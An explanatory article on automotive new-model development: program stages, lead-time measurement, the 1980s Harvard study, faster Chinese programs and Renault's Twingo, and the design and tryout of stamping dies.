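# Vehicle program launch timelines and model changeover downtime

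## The stages of a new-model program

In a new-model program, a carmaker designs a vehicle, prepares a factory to build it and brings that factory up to full output. Design and preparation commonly take two to five years. Near the end, the factory may have to stop for a weekend to more than a year while crews replace or rearrange its equipment. After restarting, it takes weeks or months to reach its planned rate. Some of the work is engineering done at a desk, and the rest is cutting steel, installing machines, testing hardware and training workers. How much advanced AI could shorten a program depends largely on the balance between the desk work and the rest.

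*Product Development in the World Auto Industry* (Clark, Chew and Fujimoto, 1987) is a Harvard study of 29 projects at twenty carmakers. It describes development as translating knowledge of the market into a concept, the concept into targets and drawings, and the drawings into tools, machine settings and operators' skills. Carmakers still organize the work in this sequence.

### From concept to full output

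A program to replace an older family hatchback at an existing plant, for example, begins with product planners, who decide which buyers the new car should attract, what it may cost and how many the company might sell. They use market surveys and forecasts of fuel prices and consumer taste, though FenderBender's *Defining the Automotive Product Development Process* describes this work as relying on intuition as often as on hard data. The planners also consider the factory at this stage, because the car has to fit the production cycles of the other vehicles built there. They then pass on a written statement of the concept.

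Planning and styling turn that statement into targets. Clark and colleagues list weight, horsepower, ride, handling and cost among them. Stylists express the car's look in models, and designers still make scaled and full-size clay models after the computer model exists, according to CarExpert, an Australian motoring site. Stylists and engineers must negotiate throughout. Magna, which develops and builds cars for other brands, notes that technical requirements can limit the shape and that the shape can force compromises in the layout beneath it.

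Product engineers then turn the targets into detailed drawings and computer models of the parts. An engineer sets a goal, draws alternatives, builds a prototype, tests it and selects the best result, and repeats the cycle if the test goes poorly. In the projects that Clark and colleagues studied, suppliers did the detailed engineering for about half of the parts, by purchase cost. Suppliers' own standard products made up 7 percent, and for another 44 percent the carmaker did the basic engineering and the supplier worked out the detail. The stage ends with design freeze, after which a part's design may change only by formal approval. Toolmakers wait for the freeze because a later change can mean recutting a finished tool.

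Production engineers decide how to make what the drawings show. They produce process flow charts, a plant layout, designs for tools and equipment, job descriptions for workers and programs for machines. Accounts differ on when they start. CarExpert describes their work as building up while work on the car itself winds down. Silva and Kaminski (2017), in *Proposal of framework to managing the automotive product development process*, based a reference model on the practice of Toyota, Volkswagen and General Motors. In this model, product and process development run side by side. They also surveyed people at carmakers, suppliers and design firms. Across 59 usable questionnaires, 76 percent of answers confirmed that the respondent's company carries out the activities in the model. The survey covered whether each activity takes place but not when, so the replies support the list of activities more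 than the overlap between product and process development.

The two accounts are compatible if process work starts early at a low level and peaks late. Some designs require process work to start early. CarExpert gives the example of the Bentley Continental GT, whose curved haunches came from a new forming process. The people developing that process had to work closely with the people developing the car. But Clark and colleagues warn that groups who work in parallel while much is still uncertain may run into dead ends, even if they communicate well.

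Tooling comes next. It includes the dies, molds, fixtures and grippers used for one product's parts, but not general equipment such as presses and robots. McKinsey's *Automotive product development* describes making tooling as time-consuming and expensive in any new-vehicle program. Toolmakers, either at the carmaker or at outside firms, hand over each tool at buyoff, when the customer formally accepts it after agreed tests.

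Once the carmaker has the tools, it runs pilot builds, in which workers assemble batches of vehicles before regular production. They use production parts and, increasingly, the production process to expose faults in both. Pilot builds are part of validation, the wider testing that shows the vehicle, its parts and its process meet their requirements. Each build produces a list of corrections and gives operators practice.

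The plant or line then switches from the old hatchback to the new one, a step called the changeover. Crews remove equipment that only the old car needed, install what the new car needs, and commission it by powering up, programming and debugging the machines until they run as a system. Start of production (SOP) is when the plant builds the first vehicle intended for sale, which Ford calls Job 1. The plant still runs slowly at this point. According to Silva and Kaminski, it stabilizes the process and series output after SOP, and also works to reduce cycle time, the time each car takes at a station.

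A new model affects more than the assembly plant. According to *From Idea to Product*, a handout from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the US carmakers' association, one new product can require companies to convert 100 US facilities. These include stamping, engine and transmission plants, as well as suppliers and the suppliers' own suppliers.

### The four shops of a car plant

A car plant usually has four shops, which a car passes through in order. Opel Post's *So entsteht ein Auto* (2014) charts the steps in each. In the press shop, or stamping shop, machines unwind a coil of sheet metal, cut it into flat pieces and stamp those into panels. The body shop joins the panels into a shell, from the underbody through the sides to the roof, and then adds doors, fenders and hood. The paint shop degreases the shell, gives it a phosphate coating and a protective dip, seals the seams and applies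 the paint.

In final assembly, workers take the doors off again for easier access and fit the cockpit, windows and seats. They also join the body to the powertrain, a step carmakers call the marriage. Some shops are far more automated than others. At Toyota Motor Kyushu's Lexus plant, about 1,000 robots do the welding, while assembly workers put together some 6,500 parts for each car.

A new model requires the most change in the body shop. Fixtures there hold one model's panels in exact positions while robots weld them, and every robot follows a program for that particular body. Stamping needs new dies, which may cost a lot, but the presses stay, and crews already change dies routinely between panels. A paint line can coat any body that fits its tanks and booths. Assembly workers need new parts, some new tools and new instructions, but much of the conveyor system can remain.

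The layout of Porsche's factory in Leipzig fits this ranking. According to Porsche's *Production in detail*, separate body shops for the Macan, the Panamera and the electric Macan feed a single assembly line. Carmakers' spending on launches also fits it. Mortimer (2002), in *New bodyshop paves the way to flexible car assembly*, reported a new body shop with more than 600 robots at the Ellesmere Port plant in England, which was then building the Vauxhall Vectra. Just Auto reported that Volvo added a new body line and 264 robots at Ghent for its S40 and V50. Volvo also expanded the press shop there and raised capacity by more than 100,000 cars, so the change of model explains only part of that investment.

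How much a changeover disrupts the body shop depends on the equipment already in it. David Cole, then director of the Center for Automotive Research in Michigan, told Assembly Magazine that traditional plants used fixed tooling for only two or three models. Flexible plants have robots, conveyors and fixtures that engineers can reprogram or rearrange. By then, General Motors had begun to install programmable body-shop tooling called C-Flex.

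The Alliance argues that manufacturers could once carry over assembly plants from one model to the next, but that electrification requires new supply chains and, where body materials change, new production equipment. Leipzig is a partial counterexample because its one assembly line handles combustion, hybrid and electric cars, though the electric Macan has its own body shop.

### All-new models, redesigns, facelifts and model years

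Carmakers use the word "new" for changes of very different sizes. An all-new model has a new body and a new platform, which is the underbody structure and main mounting points that several models may share. A redesign on an existing platform replaces the body and interior but keeps much of the structure beneath. A facelift, or refresh, alters bumpers, lamps, trim or electronics but leaves the main body structure unchanged. The annual model-year change is smaller still. It often consists of colors, option packages and minor corrections, and a plant can usually introduce it without special preparation.

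Writers draw these lines in different places. Clark and colleagues included projects in their study if more than half of the parts were newly designed, a criterion that covers both all-new models and thorough redesigns. In those projects, an average of 10 percent of parts were carryover parts, taken unchanged from the previous model, and 19 percent were shared with other models the company already made. *CAFE Model Documentation* (Shaulov, Clinton and colleagues, 2025) describes the US government's simulation of how carmakers respond to fuel-economy rules. The simulation includes only redesigns, which are major design changes, and refreshes, which are minor ones. A simulated carmaker can add fuel-saving technology to a vehicle only in a redesign or refresh year.

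Carmakers plan engines and transmissions over at least ten years and across two or more vehicle programs, according to the Center for Automotive Research's *Competitive Rate of Return in a Transitioning Industry*. A new hatchback may therefore launch with an engine that buyers already know. Carmakers share components mainly because of cost, since a platform has to sell in large numbers to recover the money spent on its engineering and equipment. They also share them to limit risk. The Alliance quotes a motoring journalist who considers an all-new car risky because each system has to work with a thousand other components and the carmaker is changing them all at once.

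### Lead time, downtime and ramp-up

Three periods are easy to confuse. Development lead time, as Clark and colleagues measured it, runs from the start of concept work to the first sale. Changeover downtime is the period when a plant or line builds no saleable vehicles because of a changeover. Ramp-up runs from the start of production (SOP) to the planned full rate, and the launch curve is the path of output over that period.

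The timeline below shows where all three fall in the hatchback program. Four of the dates come from the Alliance's typical schedule: the idea up to five years before sale, prototype testing three years before, Job 1 six months before, and the sale itself. The dates for the end of the old model and for reaching full production rate are illustrative.

| Month | Event | Development lead time | Changeover downtime | Ramp-up |
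|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Concept work begins | starts | | |
| 24 | Prototypes go on test | continues | | |
| 52 | Last old hatchback leaves the line | continues | starts | |
| 54 | SOP | continues | ends | starts |
| 58 | Plant reaches full rate | continues | | ends |
| 60 | First sale | ends | | |

Here the sixty months of lead time already include the two-month stop and the four-month ramp-up, so adding them would count them twice. If the carmaker had begun selling one month after SOP, lead time would have ended at month 55, three months before the plant reached full rate. Lead time also depends on the endpoints chosen. A company that counted from the first prototypes to SOP would report 30 months for the same car, half the figure in the table.

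A changeover can also last much longer than the downtime it causes. According to Siemens, which sold Magna Steyr its planning software, the company had to keep an old body line usable while preparing a line for a new product, and it did the work over several weekends. Crews can spread out a changeover in this way while the plant keeps building cars.

Platform lifespan is often mistaken for development time. The Center for Automotive Research found that platforms from the 1980s lasted 8.6 years before replacement or retirement, those from the 1990s and 2000s 7.6 years, and those from the 2010s 6.7 years. It calls this decline a 22 percent faster development cycle, but a carmaker can also replace a platform sooner by starting work on the next one earlier, without developing it any faster.

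### The critical path

Many tasks in a program run at the same time, so the program takes as long as its critical path, the longest chain of dependent tasks. Every other task has some slack, which is the amount of time it can run late without delaying the finish.

Suppose that after design freeze, a pilot build of the hatchback needs body-panel dies, which take ten months to make, and headlamp molds, which take seven. If work on both starts on the same day, the build can begin ten months later, and the headlamp molds have three months of slack.

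- If toolmakers finish the molds two months sooner, the build still begins at month ten.
- If they finish the dies two months sooner, it begins at month eight.
- If they finish the dies five months sooner, it begins at month seven, because the molds have now become critical. Two of the five months bring no gain.
- If the molds run four months late, they use up their slack and delay the build by one month.

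Similarly, Clark and colleagues point out that using carryover parts reduces engineering hours but may shorten lead time only where those parts lie on the critical path. They add that fitting such parts into a new car can require extra coordination, which offsets some of the saving. For a very successful car of the 1980s, with sales of 200,000 a year over five years, they put the cost of delay at up to nearly $1 million in lost profit per day.

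Task lengths are uncertain, so slack protects a schedule less than it appears to. Clark and colleagues therefore consider a method that allows for a range of durations more accurate than one that uses fixed times. Suppose the dies always take ten months, while the molds take seven months in three programs out of four and twelve in the fourth. The molds average 8.25 months, less than the dies. But the pilot build needs both, so it starts at month ten in three programs and month twelve in the fourth, or month 10.5 on average. A manager who planned using only the average task lengths would expect it half a month too early.

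## Development lead time and why companies differ

Full development lead time runs from concept work to first sale, but journalists, consultants and carmakers also use the term for shorter parts of a program. This explains part of the difference between a "two-year" and a "five-year" car. The rest depends on how much of the car is new, who designs it and how much of the work overlaps.

### Where the clock starts and stops

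A company may start counting lead time at concept work, program approval, or design freeze. Program approval, when management commits a budget and a team, can come a year or more after concept work begins, and design freeze comes later still. The company may stop counting at SOP or at the first sale. Suppose that management approved the hatchback in the earlier timeline at month 12 and engineers froze its design at month 30. With three possible starts and two possible ends, the car has six possible lead times.

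| Clock starts at | Months to SOP | Months to first sale |
|---|---|---|
| Concept work (month 0) | 54 | 60 |
| Program approval (month 12) | 42 | 48 |
| Design freeze (month 30) | 24 | 30 |

Real programs vary just as widely. In the late 1990s the trade magazine WardsAuto reported that most Japanese carmakers could take a model from initial concept to production in 36 months, though they preferred to allow 48. They needed 20 to 24 months from design freeze. Toyota's Ipsum minivan took four years from initial concept and 15½ months from design freeze.

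Development lead times measured from program approval leave out earlier work such as market analysis. Li, Guo and Zhao (2026) write in *解密“速成车”* ("Decoding the quick-built car"), an article for the Chinese business outlet LatePost, that all-new combustion cars take three to six years from approval to volume production. They also cite a former executive of the carmaker Li Auto who knew of a traditional company that spent 18 months on market analysis alone.

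The choice of end point for measuring lead time usually matters less, but it affects some companies more than others. In a study of launches by twelve companies, Clark and colleagues found that sales began an average of one month after SOP in Japan, two months in Europe and four months in the United States. Measuring lead time to SOP instead of the start of sales would have narrowed the gap between American and Japanese companies by three months.

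### The Harvard study of the 1980s

Clark and colleagues used the full definition for all 29 projects they studied. The cars went on sale between 1980 and 1987. The researchers grouped the projects by where engineers developed the cars, so an Opel counted as European although General Motors owned Opel.

| | Japan | United States | Europe | All projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 12 | 6 | 11 | 29 |
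| Average lead time (months) | 42.6 | 61.9 | 62.6 | 54.2 |
| Shortest and longest (months) | 35–51 | 50–77 | 46–97 | 35–97 |
| Reported engineering hours (millions) | 1.2 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Adjusted engineering hours (millions) | 2.7 | 4.9 | 6.4 | 4.6 |

Even the slowest Japanese project finished about eleven months sooner than the average American or European one. Japanese companies also reported a third as many engineering hours, so they did not achieve this speed by adding staff. The reported hours cover concept work, planning and product engineering at the carmaker, but leave out process engineering and the development of new engines and transmissions.

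The reported hours flatter companies that pass design work to suppliers or reuse old parts, because somebody else did that engineering or had done it earlier. The researchers therefore estimated what share of a car's engineering the project team had done itself, and divided the reported hours by that share:

*team's share = 1 − b × [C + S × (1 − C)]*

Here *C* is the share of parts engineering that went into carryover parts and parts common to other models, and *S* is the suppliers' share of the engineering for new parts. *b* is the share of all engineering hours spent on particular parts rather than on whole-car work such as styling and vehicle testing.

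In the average Japanese project, 18 percent of parts were not new. Suppliers did all the engineering for the 8 percent of purchased parts that were their own standard products, and about 70 percent of the engineering for the 62 percent that the carmaker specified in outline, which makes *S* about 0.51. With *b* at 0.9, the team's share is 46 percent, and 1.16 million reported hours become about 2.5 million. The researchers calculated the figure project by project and got 2.7 million. They had to estimate *b* from interviews because companies did not track hours worked outside the project team.

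The adjustment cut the ratio of American to Japanese hours from 3:1 to 1.8:1, and the ratio of European to Japanese hours from 3.1:1 to 2.4:1. The Japanese cars were also smaller and cheaper on average. For cars with the same size class, price and number of body types, a gap of 2.6 million hours remained, about as many as a whole Japanese program took.

Lead time needs no such scaling because it already includes the time suppliers spend working, but new parts and in-house design can still lengthen it. Clark and colleagues used regression, a statistical method that estimates each factor's effect with the others held constant, and reduced their estimate of Japanese companies' lead from 19.9 months to 12.5. The adjusted estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 4.4 months. *Lead Time in Automobile Product Development* (Clark and Fujimoto, 1989) also puts the real lead at about 12 months.

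Much of the reduction came from project scope, the share of parts that a company both designed new and engineered in-house. An increase in that share from 40 to 60 percent was associated with six to eight more months of lead time, depending on whether the statistical model also controlled for region. Suppliers' larger role in Japan explained differences between regions, while the share of new parts explained more of the variation within them. Additional body types required more hours of work but had no detectable effect on lead time, presumably because engineers developed the variants side by side.

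Differences in organization seem to account for part of the remaining 12 months. Japanese die engineers began designing body-panel dies before the first prototype was complete and began cutting the dies before the last prototype was complete. American and European companies usually waited. Japanese projects with more overlap between stages tended to have shorter lead times (correlation −0.64). The relationship was not significant elsewhere.

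Clark and colleagues think that overlapping development stages saved time only where engineers talked constantly. Japanese product engineers commonly released drawings to the die group three times, two of them preliminary, and discussed them informally in between. American companies overlapped their stages almost as much but passed information in formal batches, so toolmakers started work on assumptions that later proved wrong. Engineering changes made up 30 to 50 percent of the cost of body dies at American companies and 10 to 20 percent in Japan. Half of the American projects reached the market late, compared with one in six Japanese projects.

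Four of the 29 projects also had what the researchers call a heavyweight project manager, who is responsible for the concept as well as the schedule and can direct engineers in every department. These projects were faster, but because there were only four and most were Japanese, it is hard to separate the manager's effect from the other things Japanese companies did differently.

The averages probably understate how long an ordinary program took, because the researchers let each company choose its project and companies tended to pick ones they considered successful. Clark and colleagues therefore treat the results as each company's best practice. The Japanese sample also included three very small cars of a type sold mainly in Japan, but excluding them lengthened the Japanese average by only one month.

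Two economists who discussed the paper, John Meyer and Timothy Bresnahan, raised the different objection that American companies were used to building large rear-wheel-drive cars and were still learning to design small, fuel-efficient ones, which Japanese companies had built for years. Clark replied that every project in the study came at least one generation after its maker's first response to high oil prices. This weakens the objection, though a company may need more than one generation to catch up.

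### Whether Western companies caught up

For a few years, American and European companies appeared to be catching up with Japanese ones. Ellison, Clark and colleagues (1995) repeated the survey in *Product Development Performance in the Auto Industry* and found that the gap had become much smaller. They credited a larger design role for suppliers, more overlap between stages and stronger project managers. Stefan Thomke, who joined the research for a third round that examined design software, gives the same account in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Capturing the Real Value of Innovation Tools*.

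Nobeoka and Fujimoto (2004), in *Organizational Capabilities of Product Development*, combined all three rounds, covering 74 projects at 22 companies for cars launched between 1980 and 1998. They adjusted each lead time to what it would be for a compact car with two body types, 70 percent new parts and 70 percent of the design work done in-house. Adjusted lead times for Japanese programs stayed between 45 and 50 months throughout. European programs stayed above 55 months, as did American programs except those for cars launched from 1990 to 1994.

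In those years American companies were faster than Japanese ones, mainly because they spent less time on the concept. They then slowed down again. Only five American projects fall in that period, and the adjustment explains 16 percent of the variation in lead time, so the dip in American lead times may partly reflect which projects the companies supplied. It would still explain why researchers writing in 1995 saw convergence and those writing in 2004 did not.

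Western companies copied the Japanese use of suppliers, cutting their in-house share of design from more than 80 percent to about 60 percent, but this brought no lasting fall in engineering hours. Nobeoka and Fujimoto blame narrow job descriptions, which one company cannot easily change when the whole labor market uses them. Western projects also used more people, and more people in narrower jobs need more coordination. In the late 1990s, an average of 105 people worked full-time for at least a year on a Japanese project, compared with 424 on an American one and 348 on a European one.

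Japanese companies concentrated on shortening the time between design approval and first sale, because styling chosen later can match current taste more closely. By the end of the decade, several projects had cut this time to around 20 months, and a few simple ones later reached 15. WardsAuto found that every Japanese carmaker claimed to have halved its engineering time since 1990. Those claims are compatible with a much smaller fall in adjusted lead time, from 50 months to 45, because that measure starts with concept work.

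### Chinese programs and where the numbers come from

Chinese carmakers now develop new models fastest. Li and colleagues, who interviewed engineers in autumn 2026, report that a new model usually takes a Chinese carmaker 18 to 24 months if a platform already exists. Toyota, Honda and other Japanese companies typically take four to five years, according to The Straits Times' *Japanese carmakers to cut development times to counter Chinese rivals* (2026). Carscoops (2026), drawing on Bloomberg, gives roughly three to five years for established Western companies.

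The best-known comparisons come from a small number of sources, some of them consulting firms that sell advice on speeding up development.

| Source | Chinese programs | Comparison | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlixPartners, June 2024 | 20 months | 40 months | Consultancy estimate for electric-car makers |
| Reuters, July 2025 | "as little as 18 months" | Redesigns about every five years | Interviews with more than 40 people |
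| McKinsey, August 2025 | About 24 months | 40 to 50 months | Consultancy estimate for new electric-car makers |
| LatePost, October 2026 | 18 to 24 months | Three to six years for past combustion cars | Interviews with engineers |

The 20-month figure comes from AlixPartners' *The Traditional Automotive Operating Model Must Change* (2024), a press release for the firm's annual forecast, which also gives the average age of Chinese-brand models as 1.6 years. Reuters compared this age with 5.4 years for foreign brands in its investigation, available in full as Mwanaspoti's *How China’s new auto giants left GM, VW and Tesla*. But the age of the models on sale doesn't measure development time, because a company that launches many cars at once has a young range even if each car took four years to develop.

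The 18-month figure comes from Reuters and describes the fastest programs. The five-year figure given with it is the interval between redesigns at older companies, which, like platform lifespan, is not a development time. Henry, in *China speed reshapes global vehicle manufacturing*, compares the same 18 months with a typical five-year development time elsewhere, which makes the best Chinese result look like a Chinese average.

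AlixPartners has also changed its own baseline. In its *2025 Global Automotive Outlook*, the firm still describes Chinese companies as "twice as fast" but now puts the conventional program at five years. It adds that clients found ways to save up to eight months, closing about a third of the gap. That implies a gap of about 24 months and a Chinese program of about 36, well above the previous year's 20. The newer figures may measure a longer part of the development process or cover a different group of companies.

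The companies' own plans suggest they consider the gap real. Nissan aims to develop a family of SUVs in 37 months, according to The Straits Times. *Nissan to halve development times using Chinese automaker methods* (Vimal, 2026) had earlier reported a target of 30 months. Suzuki wants to reach 24 months by the end of the decade, according to *Suzuki targets 24-month vehicle development to match China's pace* (Vimal, 2026). Henry reports that Volkswagen took 36 months to develop the ID Polo and ID Cross in Europe. Carscoops reports that the company developed the ID.UNYX 08 in 24 months with the Chinese carmaker Xpeng.

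Chinese lead times could lengthen again. Gasgoo's *Building a Car in 12 Months?* (2026) describes draft rules, published in October, that would tighten control of development testing. Li and colleagues add that the draft would require at least a year of weather testing, covering two winters and a summer.

### What makes the Chinese programs shorter

McKinsey's *Racing to EV production* splits programs in China into stages. It compares new electric-car makers with other companies operating there, so it does not isolate a difference between China and the West.

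| Stage (months) | New electric-car makers | Mass-market makers | Sports-car makers | Premium makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Styling and design validation | 10 | 28 | 25 | 23 |
| Engineering, tooling and testing | 5 | 7 | 12 | 21 |
| Industrialization | 9 | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 24 | 45 | 48 | 53 |

New companies take 21 months less than mass-market companies to develop a vehicle. Styling and design validation, in which a company decides what to build and confirms the design on paper, on screen and in models, account for 18 of those months. Industrialization, the final preparation of plant and suppliers, takes about the same time across companies. McKinsey calls the timelines directional, though, and companies whose stages overlap have no clear boundary between one stage and the next.

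In its longer article, McKinsey estimates the potential saving from each of six practices. These estimates are judgments based on company announcements, outside data and interviews with industry experts, not measurements from matched programs.

| Practice | Estimated saving (months) |
|---|---|
| More simulation and automated testing, fewer prototypes | 9–11 |
| Developing software separately from hardware | 3–10 |
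| More in-house parts and closer work with suppliers | 3–4 |
| Earlier tooling and simpler tools for test parts | 1–4 |
| Fewer products, more standard and reused parts | 1–3 |
| Quicker decisions and closer tracking of the project | 1–3 |

The savings total 18 to 35 months, but the gap they are meant to explain is 16 to 26 months, so some of them must overlap or shorten tasks off the critical path. They are also hard to reconcile with the stage chart. The largest estimated saving is in testing, but the whole stage of engineering, tooling and testing is only two months shorter at the new companies than at mass-market ones. The estimates and the chart are consistent only if much of the saved testing time is part of design validation.

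AlixPartners also considers testing the main cause, but it says Chinese companies stop designing and testing a car once it meets the standards, while older companies go further than they need to. McKinsey says computers do more of the testing. A company that wants to copy the result would need software if McKinsey is right, but if AlixPartners is right it would need to lower its target, which could make its cars less durable.

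**Overlapping stages.** Neither consultancy measures the effect of overlap separately. Yun Xu, a vice-president at Geely's premium brand Zeekr, told Reuters that "old processes", in which departments wait their turn, would double or triple Zeekr's development time. Suppliers interviewed for AutoTechInsight's *The real meaning of China Speed* also credited coordination more than haste. But some overlap carries risk. Engineers told Li and colleagues that some toolmakers start before the design is final, and that some companies leave part of the testing and correction until after customers have their cars. Work postponed until after the first sale still has to be done, but it no longer counts toward lead time.

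**Reused platforms and borrowed concepts.** McKinsey's one to three months for simpler products and reused parts looks low beside the savings that engineers in China describe. Li and colleagues report that basing a new car's definition on a current best-seller saves a year and a half. A team takes the rival's specification, improves some figures and lowers the price, which lets it skip much of the market research. If it also uses most of the rival's core components, it can finish a car in as little as a year. A chassis engineer they interviewed said the full process, from requirements through design to testing, used to take more than 30 months.

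BYD makes 75 percent of the components in its Seal sedan itself, compared with 46 percent for Tesla's Model 3 and 35 percent for Volkswagen's ID.3, according to an AlixPartners analysis that Reuters cites. This seems to contradict evidence from the 1980s, when carmakers that gave suppliers more design work tended to have shorter lead times. Both could be true if close contact between designers matters more than who employs them. Nobeoka and Fujimoto report that by the late 1990s, Japanese carmakers on tight schedules had brought suppliers' engineers into their own offices, more than 1,600 at one company, so that people could design neighboring parts together before the layout was fixed.

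A carmaker that offers fewer specifications has fewer parts to design and fewer versions to test. In Autocar's *How Renault has made a new Twingo in 100 weeks*, a Renault executive says the Megane E-Tech comes in about 220 combinations of powertrain, battery, paint and other options, while a Chinese company would offer around 15 and launch them in two batches.

**Separate software.** A former supplier to Volkswagen told Reuters that the company treated small software changes like changes to physical parts and required 25,000 kilometers of road tests for each. When he changed the color of the trees in a navigation system that served three markets, the tests took 75,000 kilometers. Companies that can update software after the sale do not have to finish all of it before SOP.

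**Longer hours.** Chinese carmakers' employees often work six 12-hour days a week, a Chery engineer told Reuters. That is 72 hours, about twice the average of 35 that *What Renault's new EV reveals about the global auto industry* (Beardsley, 2026) gives for German autoworkers. None of the consultancies estimates how many months this saves. A design task that needs 1,400 hours from one engineer would take 40 weeks at 35 hours a week and just under 20 at 72, if the engineer worked equally well throughout. Zeekr also passes work between China and Sweden at the end of the day, which gives it up to 20 hours of continuous development. Longer hours don't shorten the wait for tests that need winter weather.

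### Renault's Twingo

The European carmaker Renault adopted many of these practices at once for the electric Twingo. It developed the car in 21 months, partly at a new center in Shanghai, and builds it in Slovenia. Olivier Laik, who heads the company's smallest cars, told Beardsley that a new Twingo would normally have taken 42 months.

The 21 months do not cover the whole program. Renault starts counting when it locks the product concept, according to ChinaEV Home's report on a company briefing, *Renault Banks on Retro Design, China Supply Chain for New Twingo E-Tech* (2025). Beardsley likewise places the 21 months after an initial design phase in France. Renault announced the car in late 2023, and it reached dealers about 30 months later, in April 2026. By Clark and colleagues' definition, lead time was therefore about 30 months plus any concept work before the announcement.

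The saving also depends on the program that Renault compares it with.

| Comparison | Lead time of the comparison | Months saved |
|---|---|---|
| Laik's estimate for a Twingo developed in the usual way | 42 months | 21 |
| Renault 5 and Renault 4, according to Autocar | Three years each | 15 |
| "Comparable vehicle", according to Renault's electric-car unit | About 33 months | About 12 |
| Most earlier Renaults, according to ChinaEV Home | More than 30 months | More than 9 |

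The 33 months in the table follow from Ampere's *TWINGO E-TECH ELECTRIC* (2025), in which Renault's electric-car unit says it saved about a year of design time. The unit also says the program was twice as fast as those for earlier electric models.

Renault's figures for separate phases can be used to check how much time it saved. Tech.eu's *The Twingo E-Tech is more than a car* (2025) gives cuts of 16 percent in upstream planning, 41 percent in development and 26 percent in industrialization. The 21 months cover development and industrialization, so the overall cut should lie between 26 and 41 percent. If 21 months is what remained after a cut of that size, the original length was between 28 and 36 months. This range fits all the comparisons except Laik's 42 months. Autocar presents the percentages as targets, which Renault may have beaten, but a saving of 9 to 15 months has better support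 than one of 21.

Reuse accounts for some of the difference in lead time. The Twingo uses the same platform as the Renault 5 and 4 and shares many of their parts. Launch Design, a Chinese engineering firm, worked on the upper body and visible parts, while other Chinese suppliers provided the battery and the motor. Such a program has a narrow scope by Clark and colleagues' measure.

Their regression gives a rough estimate of how much time this could save. Suppose an all-new car has 75 percent new parts and the carmaker does 60 percent of the engineering on them, while a car like the Twingo has 50 percent new parts and the carmaker does 40 percent. Scope falls from 0.45 to 0.20. At the 1980s rate, which adds about 30 months as scope goes from 0 to 1, the narrower program would finish seven or eight months sooner. These shares are illustrative and the rate comes from combustion cars developed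 four decades ago, but an effect of that size is too large to ignore when comparing companies.

Yet reuse is unlikely to explain everything. The Renault 4 shares the 5's platform and also took three years. The comparison is imperfect because the 4 and 5 were developed close together, so the 4's engineers could not draw on finished parts as the Twingo's engineers could. But Renault also changed its methods. Tech.eu reports that the Twingo team went from concept freeze to an engineering prototype in about nine months, using complete virtual models and a simpler process for choosing suppliers. The Shanghai center made decisions daily, while European teams met weekly. Engineers there corrected faults during validation, and Renault sent suppliers exact specifications without first asking for their ideas. It also offered seven paint colors instead of more than 20.

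Cars derived from the Twingo should take even less time to develop. CarsGuide, citing Automotive News, gives 16 months from concept to production for the related models from Nissan and Renault's budget brand Dacia. In the late 1990s, WardsAuto considered 12 months within reach for Japanese derivatives that shared 60 to 90 percent of their components, but that figure starts at design freeze and so excludes the concept and design work included in the 16 months. The Chinese programs of 18 to 24 months are a closer match for the Twingo and its relatives because they also start from an existing platform, though a fair comparison still requires the same start and end points. Cars that need their own platform should be compared separately.

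## Tooling and its buyoff

After design freeze, toolmakers can begin the dies that will stamp the car's body panels. These dies are often on the critical path because they take so long to make. The dies for the hatchback's outer hood panel, for example, take months to design and more than half a year to build. Toolmakers then spend weeks stamping trial panels and correcting the dies.

| Step | Kind of work | Reported duration |
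|---|---|---|
| Die design | Calculation | Months |
| Casting the die bodies | Foundry work | About 30 weeks for the whole build |
| Machining and assembly | Machining, with some hand fitting | Included above |
| Tryout at the toolmaker | Trial and correction | 9 to 14 weeks |
| Shipment and tryout on the production press | Transport, then trial and correction | |

The design and building times come from *The Fabricator*, a metalworking magazine, and apply to long-run dies made of hard steel. The tryout time comes from *Integrating 3D Non-Contact Measurement in the Die Tryout Business Process* (Hammett, Geddes and Guzman, 2008), a University of Michigan study of medium to complex body parts. If the 30 weeks for building include no tryout, building and tryout together take 39 to 44 weeks, or nine to ten months.

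### From frozen drawing to finished die

Stamping a hood takes several dies, used in sequence. The draw die pulls a flat sheet into the basic shape, and later dies trim its edge, cut holes and fold its flanges. Die designers divide the work among these steps and add surplus metal around the panel for the press to grip. They simulate the forming to check that the sheet will not split or wrinkle, and can repeat the simulation without cutting or forming any metal.

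A foundry next casts the heavy die bodies with extra metal on the working surfaces, and computer-controlled machines cut those surfaces to the designed shape. Toolmakers assemble the dies and check how evenly the two halves meet, usually by coating one with dye and seeing where it marks the other. They then grind away the high spots. This trial and correction, called spotting, takes place while the die is still being built.

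Machining errors cause few of the later problems. Hammett and colleagues report that most points on a machined die lie within 0.05 mm of the computer model and nearly all within 0.1 mm. Carmakers typically allow ±0.5 mm at the critical surfaces where a large panel meets its neighbors. A die can match its design closely and still produce a bad panel, because the sheet changes shape when the press opens.

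### Why toolmakers correct the same die repeatedly

This change of shape is called springback. A press stretches and bends the sheet permanently, but part of the deformation is elastic and disappears when the press releases the metal. For a simple bend, engineers can estimate the curvature that the sheet loses:

*lost curvature ≈ 3Y / (E × t)*

Here *Y* is the stress at which the sheet begins to deform permanently, *E* is its stiffness and *t* is its thickness. Doubling the strength of a steel roughly doubles its springback. Aluminum is about a third as stiff as steel, so an aluminum sheet of the same strength and thickness springs back about three times as far. In *Improve HSS part quality before die tryout*, Thomma and Brenne (2008) name high-strength steel and aluminum as materials that can require expensive tryout loops.

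Designers compensate for springback by altering the die's shape so that the panel springs back to the intended one. AHSS Insights' *Correcting Springback*, a guide to high-strength steels, recommends doing this in the first draw, which works better and costs less than pressing the part again later. Software can also make the correction before anyone cuts a die. *Multi-Stage Forming Process Design through an Innovative, Iterative Full-Cycle Simulation* applies such a method to an aluminum hood.

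A hood curves in several directions, and its shape depends on friction, press settings and the condition of the die as well as on the sheet. To predict springback, engineers must also reproduce details such as clearances and the gap at the gripping surfaces, according to The Fabricator. Xu, Zhao and colleagues found in *On Improving the Accuracy of Springback Prediction and Die Compensation* (2007) that differences within a single grade of steel cause significant variation in springback. By the formula above, a coil 10 percent stronger than the last would spring back about 10 percent more, even in a perfectly compensated die.

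Toolmakers stamp a panel, measure it, change the dies and stamp another. Hammett and colleagues count each cycle as one iteration and report that five to nine are typical before the toolmaker's panels are approved. The number rises because a change that corrects one flange can move another, and because a 0.1 mm change in the die does not reliably move the panel by 0.1 mm.

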